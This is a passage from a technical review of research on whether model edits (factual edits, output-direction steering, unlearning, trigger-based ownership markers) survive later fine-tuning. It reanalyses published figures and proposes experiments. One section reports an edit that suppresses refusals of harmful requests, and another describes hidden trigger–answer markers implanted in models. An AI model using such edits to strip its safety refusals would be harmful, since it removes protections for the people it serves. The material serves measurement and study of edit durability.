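- For 100 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, the DoRA scores of both GPT-J and Llama2 equal the scores before fine-tuning to two decimal places.
- In the test of training only some layers, several scores listed for Llama2 match those of GPT2-XL.

The published flip ratios don't fit the success rates either. The paper's abstract reports that fine-tuning undid 25.27% of the successful zsRE edits made to GPT-J with AlphaEdit. But the success rate for that configuration fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, which requires a flip ratio between 44% and 56%. Partial credit might explain some of this mismatch.

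On CounterFact, each edit either passes or fails. All 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J passed both before and after DoRA training, so the flip ratio should be 0%, but the published figure is 2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute ratios above the net loss to emergent edits, which fail before fine-tuning and pass after it. That can't explain the 2% here, because no edit failed before training. The ratio is still a good measure if it is computed from the results for each edit.

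### What activations can show

To see how fine-tuning changes an edited model internally, Cheng and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, for 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks. They then measured how far these activations had moved from the base model's.

Editing changed activations mainly in the edited layers and the layers after them. Fine-tuning changed activations more, and by about the same amount with or without earlier edits. The two shifts were nearly perpendicular, and the model that was edited and then fine-tuned resembled the one that was only fine-tuned. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the broad changes from fine-tuning can overwrite the small, local changes from editing.

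The same pattern can occur when the edit is intact (derived here). Suppose an edit alone moves an activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and fine-tuning alone moves it to (0, 4). If both shifts remain in full, the activation moves to (1, 4) in the combined model. This combined shift has a cosine of 0.97 with the fine-tuning shift and 0.24 with the edit's shift.

The four-model design allows a better measurement. Let a be the edited-only activation minus the base activation, and let a′ be the edited-then-fine-tuned activation minus the fine-tuned-only one. The share of the edit's original shift that remains is

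⟨a′, a⟩ / ‖a‖²

where the numerator is the dot product. In the example both differences are (1, 0), so the share is 1. Subtracting the fine-tuned-only model removes the shift that fine-tuning would have caused anyway.

In GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama2, edits that survived fine-tuning had caused larger initial changes than those that were erased, and the gap narrowed after fine-tuning. These edits may have survived because their new answers had larger leads over the old ones, but the difference could also reflect which facts happened to be in each group.

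Cheng and colleagues also say that the shifts of erased edits pointed slightly more in the direction of fine-tuning than those of stable edits. The evidence is unclear, because the curves they cite as higher are labelled as stable edits.

### Pretrained facts as a control

Wen and Zhang compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT2-XL had learned in pretraining. They used only facts for which the correct answer was at least 0.1 more probable than the next most likely answer. They also removed training passages that shared content words with the tested facts, so the training text could not contradict or repeat those facts.

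They then trained the model on four tasks, each with its own stopping rule:

| Task | Training examples | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 60,000 | Loss below 3.1 |
| True CounterFact statements the model had got wrong | 3,000 | Accuracy above 70% |
| Classifying film reviews | 25,000 | Accuracy above 95% |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | Loss below a set level |

These rules match the models on what they have learned better than training for a fixed number of steps would. They don't guarantee equal changes to the weights, so a tester should also record the size of the later update U and, for edits to a single matrix, its effect Uk at each key k.

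Retention of the pretrained facts stayed near 80% throughout fine-tuning, whichever editing method they had used. ROME's edits had lower retention than the pretrained facts on the web text, classification and instruction tasks. MEMIT, which inserted ten facts at a time, did worse than ROME. The results on Llama3-8B after instruction training were similar:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
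|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN, like MEND, trains a network to compute edits. It did best in this test, but it changed the last few layers, while the other two methods changed layer 6 or layer 1. Its better result could therefore come from the method, the choice of layers, or both.

Pretrained facts were less sturdy than their steady 80% retention suggests. Editing alone had already lowered their retention from 100% to about 80%, which probably removed the most fragile facts before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning without any editing also left about 80% of pretrained facts. Edited facts all started at 100%, so the fair comparison for their losses is this drop of about a fifth. ROME's loss on Llama3-8B was three times as large.

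ROME's edits started with a larger lead over competing answers than pretrained facts had, so a small initial lead can't explain why edits were lost in fine-tuning. In GPT2-XL, the inserted answers had an average probability above 99%, and an answer at 99% leads every competitor by at least 4.6 logits. Before editing, the pretrained answers averaged 40.9% and their nearest competitors 9.2%, a lead of about 1.5 logits (both leads calculated here). Fine-tuning therefore reduced a typical failed edit's lead by more than 4.6 logits, while most pretrained facts survived with a much smaller lead.

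Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last because the model learned them from many different sentences and stores them across several layers. An edit depends on a few layers and often on one phrasing. If several matrices support a fact, the changes fine-tuning makes to them may partly cancel out, but the experiment didn't test this.

ROME did best of all the methods on the CounterFact statements, where fine-tuning one layer and MALMEN did poorly. Wen and Zhang propose that ROME ties the edit to CounterFact's sentence format, so training on the same format helps preserve the edit. The shared format needn't disturb ROME's edits, because ROME takes its key at the end of the subject's name, and the training statements were about other subjects, whose keys may overlap little with those of the edited subjects.

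### Does training overwrite AlphaEdit's null space?

Cheng and colleagues explain AlphaEdit's greater losses by arguing that training can freely overwrite the null space that holds its edits. The gradient in those directions should be small, however. For plain gradient descent, let G be the gradient averaged over the training tokens, and let b be an input direction of length 1. Then (derived here)

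‖Gb‖ ≤ δ_rms √(bᵀCb)

where C is the key covariance of the fine-tuning text and δ_rms is the root-mean-square length of the error signals. If b has an eigenvalue of 0.01, AlphaEdit's usual cut-off, this limit is a hundredth of the limit for a direction with an eigenvalue of 100. Training would therefore have little opportunity to overwrite the null space, unless the fine-tuning text used those directions much more than the editor's sample did.

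The default projector also removes only a few dozen directions, and Yang and colleagues found the same on other models. It therefore treats almost every direction as part of the null space, including directions the model uses for particular facts.

MEMIT's edits can depend even more on rare inputs. Take a key (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) and a diagonal C with entries 100, 1 and 0.1. AlphaEdit with a cut-off of 10 drops the first input and treats the other two alike, whereas MEMIT divides each component by its eigenvalue. If we scale both edits to add exactly 1 to the output, the results are (derived here):

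| Method | E | Share of squared norm on the rarest input | Norm | Typical loss if drift follows ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | (0.004, 0.43, 2.14) | 96% | 2.18 | 0.80 |
| AlphaEdit | (0, 1.20, 0.60) | 20% | 1.34 | 1.21 |

The last column has an arbitrary scale and assumes that the covariance of key drift is proportional to C. If training mainly overwrote the rarest directions, MEMIT's edit should appear the more vulnerable of the two.

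The example suggests that key drift might explain AlphaEdit's greater losses. When keys drift along moderately common directions, AlphaEdit's edit loses more because it relies more on those directions. If drift were equally likely in every direction, MEMIT's edit would lose more because it has the larger norm. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the direction of key drift, so their results don't show which case applies.

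LoRA's random directions are a weaker explanation because, for a given U and key, they disturb both methods' edits equally. They also can't explain AlphaEdit's collapse on GPT2-XL, which happened under full fine-tuning.

Edit size could matter because larger edits tend to be more sensitive to key drift. Cheng and colleagues don't report the norms of their edits. Their finding that surviving edits caused larger activation changes doesn't settle the question, because an edit can have a large norm and still change the output at its key only slightly.

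The comparison may also cover different facts for each method. AlphaEdit succeeded more often at first, so its successful edits may include fragile ones that MEMIT failed to install. With 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama2, AlphaEdit's success fell from 93% to 50% under LoRA, and MEMIT's fell from 51% to 47%. Because the final rates were close, most of AlphaEdit's extra loss could come from edits that MEMIT had failed to make. With 100 edits, however, the initial gap was only 7 points, too small to explain AlphaEdit's extra loss of 26 points. Even when both methods install a fact, one may give it a smaller lead over other answers.

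### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would have both methods edit one layer, using the same facts, keys and target values. The researcher would scale each edit so that Ek = r exactly, which makes the initial leads equal. They would then fine-tune the unedited model once, save the change to every weight, and add those changes to each edited model.

Both edited models would then have the same U and the same key drift ε, so their outputs at the key could differ only through Eε, the edit's response to the drift (derived here). Fine-tuning each edited model separately would show whether the edits also affect the training.

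Further tests on the separately fine-tuned models could check each explanation:

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training overwrites rare directions | Remove the part of U that acts on them | Erased edits return |
| The key has drifted | Feed the old key into the trained matrix | Erased edits return |
| LoRA's random directions disturb the key | Repeat the run with a new random matrix A | Different edits fail |
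| One method makes larger edits | Compare edits of equal norm | The gap between methods shrinks |
| One method gives smaller leads | Compare unscaled edits with equal initial leads | The gap between methods shrinks |

The first test needs a strict definition of "rare". With AlphaEdit's default cut-off, removing every part of U that acts on the null space would delete most of U, and the edits would return regardless of why they were lost. The test also needs a control that removes an equally large part of U acting on other directions.

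Testing more edits also makes the measured retention rate more precise. If the rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 edits and 1.6 points with 1,000 (calculated here). These figures account for the choice of facts but not for variation between training runs. Cheng and colleagues repeated some LoRA and DoRA runs with other random seeds, but they report the variation in task scores, not in edit retention. Repeated runs should therefore record which edits fail each time.

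## Testing projection edits: intact weights, changed behaviour

An output projection edit acts on one output direction d rather than on one key. To test how well such edits last, Glass and colleagues edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, trained all the weights further, and then examined the models' behaviour and the edited matrices. In several runs the old behaviour returned even though the edit was almost intact.

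### Brevity after further training

One of their edits made answers shorter. To find the direction d, they gave each model questions that invite long answers, with and without a request to be brief, and took the difference between its average internal states in the two cases. The edit amplified the output along d by an amount that varied by layer. They then measured the average answer length L, in tokens, on 300 prompts that each asked for a very brief summary.

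Their preservation score compares the length after further training with the lengths before and after the edit:

P = (L_base − L_trained) / (L_base − L_edited)

A score of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means answers are as long as the original model's. The score exceeds 1 if training makes answers shorter than the edit did.

Supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. Reinforcement learning used prompts from a different dataset and a reward model trained on human preferences. The results for brevity were:

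| Model | Original length | After the edit | After supervised training | P, supervised | After reinforcement learning | P, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
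| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

The mean of 0.73 after supervised training describes none of the models well. The three Llama models stayed at least as brief as the edit had made them, while SOLAR lost the whole effect. Qwen lost most of it, but its answers were so short to begin with that the loss was only about ten tokens.

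Reinforcement learning also shortened the answers of models without the edit, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. If the numerator of P is measured from these trained but unedited models, the mean score for reinforcement learning falls from 1.03 to 0.86 (calculated here), so most of the edit's effect remained. Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after supervised training, so the 0.73 could be too high or too low. The scores of 1.18 and 1.22 suggest that supervised training also shortened some models' answers.

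### Suppressed refusals and opposing data

The second edit, which suppressed refusals of harmful requests, lowered the mean refusal rate on 100 such requests from 90% to 6%. The rate rose to 61% after supervised training (mean preservation 0.31) and was 7% after reinforcement learning (preservation 0.98).

The edit to SOLAR still prevented some refusals after supervised training, even though its preservation score was −0.04. Training raised the unedited model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, but the edited model refused only 62% of the time after the same training. Measured against trained but unedited models, mean preservation across all five models is 0.38 instead of 0.31 (calculated here).

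Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 of the examples they used. Each refusal reinforces the behaviour that the refusal edit suppressed, whereas little in the data explicitly encourages long answers.

Earlier work supports the idea that a few examples can change how often a model refuses. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports large safety improvements from a small set of such examples. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), researchers added 2,483 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, to mathematics training, and the model complied with almost no harmful requests in two tests. That is about ten times as many examples as Glass and colleagues estimate for their own data, and because they didn't vary the number of refusals,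 their experiment can't show how many it takes to undo the edit. SOLAR's loss of brevity also suggests that a behaviour can return without examples that plainly oppose the edit.

The results don't show that reinforcement learning disturbs edits less than supervised training does, because the two used different data and different amounts of training. Supervised training ran for 1,024 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00001, and reinforcement learning for about 420 steps at 0.000001. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough guide to how far Adam can move a weight. The result was about 24 times as large for supervised training, or about 12 times after allowing for its falling learning rate (calculated here).

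The algorithm may also matter, because supervised training supplies refusals for the model to copy, while reinforcement learning can reward only refusals that the model writes itself. About 420 steps of 256 prompts each use roughly 107,500 prompts. If 0.1% of those were harmful and the edited model refused 6% of the harmful ones, training would have had only about six refusals to reward (this report's estimate). To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the amount of training, researchers would have to use the same prompts for both algorithms and match the size of the later update U.

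### Two measures of weight persistence

Glass and colleagues used two main measures of how much of the edit training had undone. The reversal fraction, −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖², is the share of the edit E that U cancels. The vector recovery ratio instead compares how strongly the matrix can write along d at each stage:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

It is 0 if that strength hasn't changed since the edit and 1 if it is back to its original value.

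Both measures stayed very low. Training reversed at most 0.79% of an edit, and 0.09% on average over the 20 runs. Mean ρ was 0.004, and no run reached 0.02. Behavioural recovery, 1 − P, did not correlate significantly with ρ (r = 0.23, n = 20, p = 0.32).

The correlation of 0.23 is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. If the 20 runs were independent, it would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.61 (calculated here). The runs came from only five models, so the estimate is even less certain.

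The ratio ρ also measures different things in different runs. Suppose dᵀW originally has length 1, and training adds a perpendicular row of length 0.02. The reversal fraction is zero because none of the original pattern has returned. But ρ is 2% if the edit removed all output along d, and 0.08% if it removed half (derived here).

After complete removal, ρ measures any new writing along d, but after a partial change or an amplification, it mostly measures changes that restore the original pattern. Six of the 20 runs used complete removal, so the correlation mixes the two cases. Glass and colleagues attribute the low ρ to the update being nearly perpendicular to the original pattern, but this doesn't explain the six complete-removal runs, where ρ depends only on the update's length along d.

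### Why so little of the edit was reversed

The reversal fraction equals minus the cosine between U and E, multiplied by ‖U‖/‖E‖. It can therefore be small because U is nearly orthogonal to E or because U is small relative to E. For an output projection edit of strength a, only the part of U along d affects the reversal fraction. Let u(d) = ‖dᵀU‖ / ‖dᵀW‖, the size of that part relative to the original matrix's output strength along d. For a single matrix, the reversal fraction cannot exceed u(d)/|a| (derived here).

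The appendices give these averages:

| Edit and training | u(d) | Multiple of random directions | Reversal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity, supervised | 1.35% | 1.65 | 0.043% |
| Brevity, reinforcement | 0.65% | 3.45 | 0.009% |
| Refusal, supervised | 2.13% | 2.52 | 0.268% |
| Refusal, reinforcement | 0.71% | 4.06 | 0.042% |

With complete removal and a u(d) of 2.13%, training could have reversed at most 2.13% of the edit, even if the whole update along d had directly opposed it. The low reversal fractions show that these training runs left the edit in the matrix, but not that longer training would.

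By this report's estimate, the whole update U was about a third as large as the edit E, but spread over thousands of directions. Along random directions, U's relative size averaged 0.55%, which suggests that its norm was about 0.55% of W's. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 4,096 output directions, so completely removing a typical one takes an edit with 1/64, or 1.6%, of W's norm.

For the six runs with complete removal, Glass and colleagues report a mean cosine of 0.071 between dᵀU and dᵀW. Its square is the share of the update's squared norm along d that lay on the original pattern, only about 0.5%. Their figure of about 93% for the part pointing away from that pattern is one minus the cosine, which isn't a share of the norm. Still, unrelated vectors with thousands of entries would typically have a cosine of around 0.01, so the update may have leaned slightly towards restoring the old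 weights.

Averaged over all runs, u(d) was 2.9 times as large as for random directions, so training changed the weights along d more than usual. The edit may not be the cause, because a direction that controls refusals or answer length may receive larger error signals than a random one in any model. Measuring u(d) in the unedited models after the same training would test this. The ratio was also higher after reinforcement learning, where both behaviours lasted, than after supervised training.

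### When a small weight change restores the output

Neither weight measure shows how much the matrix writes along d on the relevant prompts. The measures therefore don't establish Glass and colleagues' conclusion that, since training didn't undo the edit, the behaviour must have returned by other pathways.

Later training can fully undo an edit's effect on one input even when ρ and the reversal fraction are small, as a two-input example shows (derived here). Suppose the original matrix writes along d with the pattern (0.02, 1), so the input (1, 0) produces an output of 0.02. An edit removes the whole pattern, and later training adds (0.02, 0). ρ is only 2% and the reversal fraction is 0.04%, but the output for (1, 0) is back to 0.02, its value before the edit.

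Something similar could happen in a real model. Fine-tuning first restores the output along d for inputs like the training text, but most of the original pattern may respond to other inputs.

An amplifying edit can also lose its effect even if training leaves the edited matrix unchanged. If the edit multiplies the matrix's output along d by 1.5, and training changes earlier layers so that the original matrix's output along d would be a third smaller, the two effects cancel (derived here).

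Recording the output along d on the test prompts before and after training would reveal both cases. A broad comparison of activations might miss them. For example, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar two whole sets of activations are and so can stay high when only one direction has changed.

Another test would replace U with U − ddᵀU in every edited matrix, which removes the part of U along d and keeps everything else that training changed. If the old behaviour remains, another pathway must be able to produce it. If the edit's effect returns, the small update along d was needed to recover the old behaviour (derived here).

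### The evidence for other pathways

*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier workshop version, suggests in its abstract that fine-tuning develops alternate pathways that weaken the edit's effect. The final paper says more cautiously that models appear to do so. Glass and colleagues did not trace any such pathway or find out whether it existed before training. They measured the weights of the matrices that write attention and MLP outputs, but not the input embeddings or the matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values.

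Models contain backups that training could strengthen. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled an attention layer in a 7-billion-weight model while it recalled facts. Changes in other layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit, with no further training. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small, where eight known backup attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) looked unimportant until the three main heads were removed. But *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work that attributes part of such compensation to LayerNorm, which rescales the model's internal vectors, rather than to backups.

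In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took a small model that labels names in text and set to zero the half of its neurons most closely tied to place names. Its score for labelling names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had originally responded to similar words. This shows that a behaviour can move to other neurons, but the retraining directly rewarded the lost skill, a much stronger pressure than training on a few hundred refusals.

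Unedited matrices can help a model recover knowledge, too. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and golf, from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model on related paragraphs that didn't contain the test answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 22.8% to 70% when the erasure had changed only MLP layers, and from 22.2% to 47% when it had also removed the concept from the token embeddings. Both versions started near 25%, the chance level, so the difference suggests that the untouched embeddings made relearning easier.

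In a very small network, by contrast, later training can move the weights back along the direction of the edit. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses and then erased one. Further training often revived the clause, even when the data contained only other clauses. For each neuron, they measured the share of the later weight change that was parallel to the change made by the erasure, and the averages were between 0.91 and 1.00. The measure ignores sign, so it can't by itself distinguish undoing the erasure from extending it. Vectors with so few entries also align easily by chance, but the expected average for four entries is only about 0.42 (calculated here), far below the measured values. A two-layer network has few other ways to recover the behaviour, which may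 be why its recovery looks so different from that of a large language model.

Glass and colleagues expect that steering along the same direction again would not reverse a recovery, but they did not try it. Results from related settings give some reason to doubt this:

- In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a direction taken from the original Llama-3.3-70B raised the honesty score of a later fine-tuned version from 46.2% to 79.4%.
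- *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors trained to improve mathematics in one model usually also helped related models.
- *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that adding the same unlearning update again still removed knowledge, even from models trained on the very data they were meant to forget.

The last case is the closest, because training had restored what the first update removed, but that update wasn't confined to a single output direction.

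### Why the failure differs from that of factual edits

A factual edit usually inserts an answer that the model didn't give before. Fine-tuning can remove that answer without teaching the old one, as in Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile example. In the refusal experiment, the model had already learned to refuse, and some of the training examples rewarded refusing, so the training only had to make an existing behaviour more likely again.

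In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a small model that had learned English and Korean and trained it until its outputs closely matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, whereas a model trained from random weights to produce the same outputs learned it much more slowly. The first model's weights had evidently kept something useful for relearning Korean that its outputs didn't show.

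In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term "elasticity" for a similar tendency of models to drift back, under further fine-tuning, towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They found it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

Opposing data isn't always necessary for such a return. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, made an image generator forget 100 celebrities and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. These are the shares of test images in which a classifier recognised the erased person:

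| Erasure method | How it changes the weights | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Training | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | Training | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | Closed-form edit and LoRA training | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 0.1% | 0.4% |

UCE's edit lasted almost perfectly, but this may not be because it is closed-form. UCE changes only the layers that connect the text to the image, and it redirects a celebrity's name to a general concept such as "a person". The further training contained no pictures of the erased celebrities, so it did not directly teach the model to link their names and faces again.

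## Making an edit last, or removing one

The available measures depend on who controls the later training. A company that fine-tunes its own edited model can freeze layers, add training examples or restrict the updates. Someone who publishes an edited model for others to train can change only the edit itself.

### Editing with several phrasings

Wen and Zhang suspect that edits fade partly because each relies on one phrasing. If so, computing an edit from several phrasings might make it last longer, but they did not test this.

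The geometry gives some reason to expect that fitting an edit to several phrasings helps it last. A rank-one edit E = rbᵀ adds its full residual r at a key k if b · k = 1. If the editor enforces this condition at the keys of several phrasings, it also holds at every weighted average of those keys. The edit therefore still adds its full residual if later training moves the key for one phrasing straight towards the key for another (derived here).

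In the two-input example, suppose the original key is (0.6, 0.8) and a second phrasing produces the key (0.8, 0.6). The edit that adds exactly 1 at both keys is (0.714, 0.714). If training moves the first key halfway to the second, this edit loses nothing, while the ideal projection edit (0, 1.25) loses 0.125. However, it disturbs ordinary text by 51.5 instead of 1.56, because with only two inputs the edit has to use the one that is common in ordinary text. A real matrix has far more directions available, but each extra phrasing still narrows the choice. Extra phrasings also do not reduce the direct disturbance Uk.

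Later training often weakens edits more on rephrased prompts than on the edited wording. *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the fine-tuning study discussed above, reports results for both. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT2-XL, LoRA training lowered success on CounterFact from 100% to 89.3% for the edited prompts and from 95.8% to 74.6% for paraphrases. With 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, success fell by 4.8 points for the edited prompts and 12.4 for paraphrases. On zsRE, the same GPT-J configuration lost about 30 points on both kinds of prompt. A test that uses only the edited wording can therefore overstate how well an edit has lasted.

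### Freezing layers

In the freezing experiments described earlier, Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted as well as pretrained facts did when training changed only the last few layers of GPT2-XL. The model retained about as many pretrained facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. But training fewer layers took more passes through the data to reach the same stopping point. Wen and Zhang also warn that freezing limits what the model can learn and cannot work once earlier edits occupy every layer. They tested only one edit at a time.

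Cheng and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They report that training only the edited layers, or only the unedited ones, removed more edits than training every layer. For Llama2 with AlphaEdit, they report success rates after training every layer of 98% with 100 edits and 90.55% with 1,000.

Those two baselines are almost certainly wrong. They equal the GPT2-XL results for the same kind of training, and so do the accompanying scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts. The paper's own results for Llama2 are 61.0% and 56.9%. The scores for selective training do appear to belong to Llama2, because their neighbouring-fact scores are close to that model's other results. This table uses the Llama2 baselines and adds two GPT-J experiments whose baselines agree with the rest of the paper. All the runs used DoRA, and the figures are success rates on the edited prompts:

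| Model and edits | Before training | All layers | Only edited layers | Only unedited layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, 100 AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 100% | 61.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama2, 1,000 AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 99.1% | 56.9% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT, zsRE | 99.1% | 89.9% | 95.8% | 86.4% |
| GPT-J, 100 AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the correct baselines, training only the edited layers never removed more edits than training all layers. Training only the unedited layers removed more in one case, by 3.5 points, and preserved slightly more edits on Llama2. We calculate that both differences are less than two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent samples. The paper's abstract recommends training the edited layers to remove edits, but its conclusion says that this does not help.

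Freezing only the edited layers protects edits poorly. When Cheng and colleagues did this on Llama2, 28% to 40% of the edited prompts failed although the edited matrices had not changed. This doesn't conflict with Wen and Zhang's result, because Cheng and colleagues still trained the layers before the edited ones and those immediately after. Training the earlier layers lets the keys drift.

To prevent both key drift and direct disturbance, a trainer has to freeze the token embeddings and every layer through the last edited one (derived here). In Llama2-7B, with edits in layers 4 to 8 (counting from 0), that leaves 23 of 32 layers to train. Training those later layers can still undo the edit, as it did in Wen and Zhang's runs that began training at layer 10.

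Restricting training to the edited layers also made the models worse at the new tasks. These are average scores on the eight commonsense tasks, recalculated here from the individual scores because the published averages don't match them:

| Model and edits | All layers | Only edited layers | Only unedited layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, 100 AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 68.1% | 79.2% |
| Llama2, 1,000 AlphaEdit | 80.0% | 68.2% | 73.0% |
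| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT | 67.1% | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-J, 100 AlphaEdit | 67.8% | 44.4% | 56.7% |

The drop in scores was about 12 points on Llama2 and 23 to 27 on GPT-J, larger than the slight drop Cheng and colleagues describe. More than half of the Llama2 drop came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, where the score with 100 edits fell from 89.8% to 29.2%. Without HellaSwag, the average drop on Llama2 was about 5 points. The poor learning on GPT-J may also explain why more MEMIT edits survived in that model when only the edited layers were trained.

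### Keeping the edits in the training data

A trainer can mix examples of the edited facts into the later training data, a technique called replay. If the edit starts to weaken, the loss on those examples rises, and their gradients raise the probability of the edited answer again.

The decay model from earlier shows how many examples this might take. Let a share p of the training examples teach the edit, with curvature κ along its direction, while the rest pull the edit towards zero with curvature λ. The combined loss is lowest when the edit has strength (derived here)

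e* = pκ / ((1 − p)λ + pκ)

With κ = 10 and λ = 1, a 1% share of replay preserves 9% of the edit's strength, and a 10% share preserves 53%. If the task loss is flatter in the edit's direction, with λ = 0.01, a 1% share preserves 91%. So an edit that barely interferes with the new task should need little replay.

The best evidence on replay discussed so far concerns a behaviour rather than a fact. Researchers mixed safe responses into mathematics training to keep a model from complying with harmful requests. Wen and Zhang filtered out any training text that might have repeated the edited facts, so their results don't show how much replaying those facts would help.

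Replaying examples of the edit during later training requires control over the training data and takes up part of the training run. The examples should cover several phrasings, because the model might otherwise learn only the replayed wording. A good score on the edited fact after training doesn't show that the original edit survived, since the model may have learned the answer again in other weights. This matters little to someone correcting facts, but the score would mislead someone studying whether the original edit lasts.

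### Keeping later updates away from the key

Instead of adding examples, a trainer can stop the edited matrix from changing its output at the key. Let the columns of K be the keys to protect, and assume that none is a combination of the others. The matrix

Q = I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ

removes the part of a vector that lies in their span. If the trainer multiplies every update to the edited matrix by Q on the right, then UK = 0, so the direct disturbance is zero at every protected key (derived here).

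In the two-input example, a training token with input (1, 0) would normally change the output at the key (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by Q replaces (1, 0) with (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the key, so the update leaves the output at the key unchanged. The update also changes the output at (1, 0) by 36% less than it would without Q. This reduction is larger for inputs that overlap more with the key.

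The trainer has to project the optimiser's final update, not just the gradient, because Adam's rescaling can bring back a component along the key. For LoRA, the trainer can choose an A with AK = 0 and freeze it, so that the update U = BA gives UK = BAK = 0 for any B (derived here).

Each key blocks at most one input direction, so a hundred edits would block at most 1.6% of the 6,400 directions in GPT2-XL, but 10,000 edits could block them all. The projection also doesn't stop earlier layers from changing the key, or later layers from changing how they use the output. The projection is most useful when the edited layer has to train but the layers before it can stay frozen.

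Cheng and colleagues propose projecting later updates away from the edit and penalising shifts in the model's activations, but test neither. The closest result discussed above is from CrispEdit's sequential version, which protected earlier edits from later edits but not from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Editing again after training

An editor who has the trained model can edit it again. The editor should first run the prompt through the trained model to get its new key, then compute the residual that is still missing. If training has removed 30% of the edit's effect at the key, the new edit needs only 30% of the original residual. Adding the original E again could overshoot, raising the output in the two-input example to 1.7 instead of 1 (derived here).

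Editing can take little computation. Wang and colleagues inserted ten associations into Llama2-7B in under two minutes on a single GPU, using less than 30 GB of memory. Maintaining the edits takes more work, because someone has to keep a list of them, test every model derived from the original, and repeat the repair after each round of training.

Editing a model after fine-tuning, rather than before, may also help it learn its new task. Cheng and colleagues report that 122 of 144 edited models scored lower after fine-tuning than unedited models given the same training. In the worst case, AlphaEdit edits reduced Llama2's average after LoRA training from 79.9% to 36.1%. They attribute this drop to 100 edits, but the individual task scores show that it was 1,000. With DoRA instead of LoRA and the same number of edits, the average was 80.0%, so the LoRA run may simply have gone wrong.

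Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wen and Zhang tested a second edit after training. Anyone who tries one should test the model on the new task as well as on the edited facts, since the second edit could damage what the model has just learned.

### The ownership markers that lasted

FPEdit, the method for marking who owns a model, produced much more durable edits than the studies of factual edits. Wang and colleagues insert ten markers with AlphaEdit's formula. One marker pairs the trigger "CHEMICAL EPONYM" with the answer "CAFFEINE".

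In one experiment, researchers marked four models and trained each on three sets of instructions, for three passes through the data. They then sent every trigger ten times, sampling the answers with some randomness, and counted a response as a success only if it began with the right answer. Retention ranged from 94% to 100%, and averaged 98.3% after full fine-tuning and 99.6% after LoRA. On a separate set of 69,000 financial examples, it never fell below 96%.

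The gap is clearest on Llama2. FPEdit's markers stayed at 100% with LoRA and between 97% and 100% with full fine-tuning, whereas success on Cheng and colleagues' 100 zsRE edits, made with AlphaEdit in the same layers, fell to 58.0% and 21.8%. On GPT-J, by contrast, the factual edits survived full fine-tuning too. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | FPEdit | Cheng and colleagues' factual edits |
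|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 10 | 100 to 10,000 |
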